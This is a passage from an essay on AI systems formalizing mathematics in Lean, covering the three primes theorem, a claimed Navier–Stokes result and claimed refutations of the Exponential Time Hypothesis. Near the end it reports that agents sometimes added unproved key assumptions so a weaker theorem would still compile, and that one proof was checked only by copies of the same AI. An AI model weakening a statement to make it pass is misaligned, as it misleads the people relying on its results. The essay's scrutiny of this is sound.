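The FLT formalization used billions of tokens and a research model that the public could not use. Anthropic's researchers also ran a much smaller project, using three personal Claude Max subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents worked entirely through Prove2Me and finished in three days. At about $200 a month each, the subscriptions cost about $600, or $60 when prorated to three days.

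The proof uses the circle method of Hardy and Littlewood. For an odd number N, let S(α) be the sum of e^(2πipα) over all primes p up to N. The number of ways to write N as an ordered sum of three primes is then

∫₀¹ S(α)³ e^(−2πiNα) dα.

Multiplying out the cube shows why. Each triple of primes contributes the integral of e^(2πi(p₁+p₂+p₃−N)α), which is 1 if the primes add up to N and 0 otherwise. The main part of the integral comes from values of α near fractions with small denominators, where one can estimate S(α) from how primes are spread among remainders. The hard part is showing that the other values of α contribute less. For large enough N, the total is then positive, so at least one triple of primes adds up to N.

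This takes serious analysis, but the objects are primes, sums and integrals. It belongs with the prime number theorem among results whose definitions Buzzard considered easy. The experiment is good evidence that formalizing a major theorem of this kind now takes little effort, but it has little bearing on theorems about Shimura varieties.

AI companies have also begun to formalize their own new results as they produce them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents solutions that a pre-release version of its Astra model found. Astra then formalized each argument in Lean. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 in tokens at an earlier model's price. Anthropic reports that Claude often writes the Lean proof of a new result alongside the informal one, and that it seems to use the unfinished formal proof to test its ideas.

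The largest result of this kind came on 8 September, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. According to the company's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra formalized and verified it in another 17. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, working on a rival project with Levent Alpöge, also had proofs checked in Lean.

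Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI's paper is 166 pages long. Formalizing it in 17 hours works out to about 234 pages a day, within the range for FLT. But a model from the same company had just written the proof, so the formalizer was less likely to face thirty years of scattered literature, and Mathlib covers calculus well.

Cook compares the 17 hours with Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk's 2005 rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes one work-week. Assuming that a research page takes 20 times as long, Cook gets 132,800 person-hours for the paper and concludes that the work required fell by four orders of magnitude. But this compares hours of labour with hours of elapsed time. If a thousand agents had shared the formalization, they would have worked 17,000 agent-hours, about an eighth of Cook's figure.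 The factor of 20 is also a guess. Forecasters did have the 2005 rule, though, and even without the extra factor it gives 47 to 71 work-years for 2,000 to 3,000 pages of FLT.

### When the final statement needs checking

On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with proofs in Lean. The hypothesis is that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of short logical conditions can all hold at once. The final statement of a formal refutation has to rely on definitions of an algorithm and its running time, whereas the final statement of FLT uses none of the agents' definitions.

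Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked OpenAI's Lean statement by hand. It correctly states the intended result, but with a weaker bound on the running time than the paper's main theorem. The weaker bound is still less than exponential, so it is enough to refute the hypothesis. Checking by the kernel can't reveal that the formal proof establishes less than the printed one. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper as saying that "AI models, not a mechanical check" compared the company's Lean proof with the printed version.

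The optimization papers give an idea of how often such differences occur in less famous work. All 20 of Bai's projects compiled without a `sorry`. Four experts, two per paper, then compared the formal statements with the papers and judged 473 of 494 items (95.7%) faithful. The 21 mismatches came from seven papers, and in the worst of these a quarter of the statements were wrong.

Some of the risk came from letting agents add an assumption to a theorem when they had repeatedly failed to prove it and decided that one was missing. Often this was legitimate, because papers state assumptions once at the start and then stop mentioning them. But an agent could also assume a key fact that it was supposed to prove, and the weaker theorem would still compile. For FLT, doing this to the final theorem would have made it fail the comparison with Mathlib's statement. For an ordinary paper, someone has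 to read the statements, and Bai's team needed specialists in both optimization and Lean to do it.

The later projects are also narrower than FLT in that optimization, fluid equations, prime sums and logical formulas all need fewer layers of new definitions than modular curves and their Jacobians do. Among the projects discussed here, only the class field theory that OpenAI's Sol wrote in June comes close to needing as many. *Paper2Lean* achieved its low cost per page after building the background library, as Gloeckle's team had predicted would happen once the textbooks were in place. A paper on the Langlands program would have no such library to draw on, except perhaps the one Claude built.
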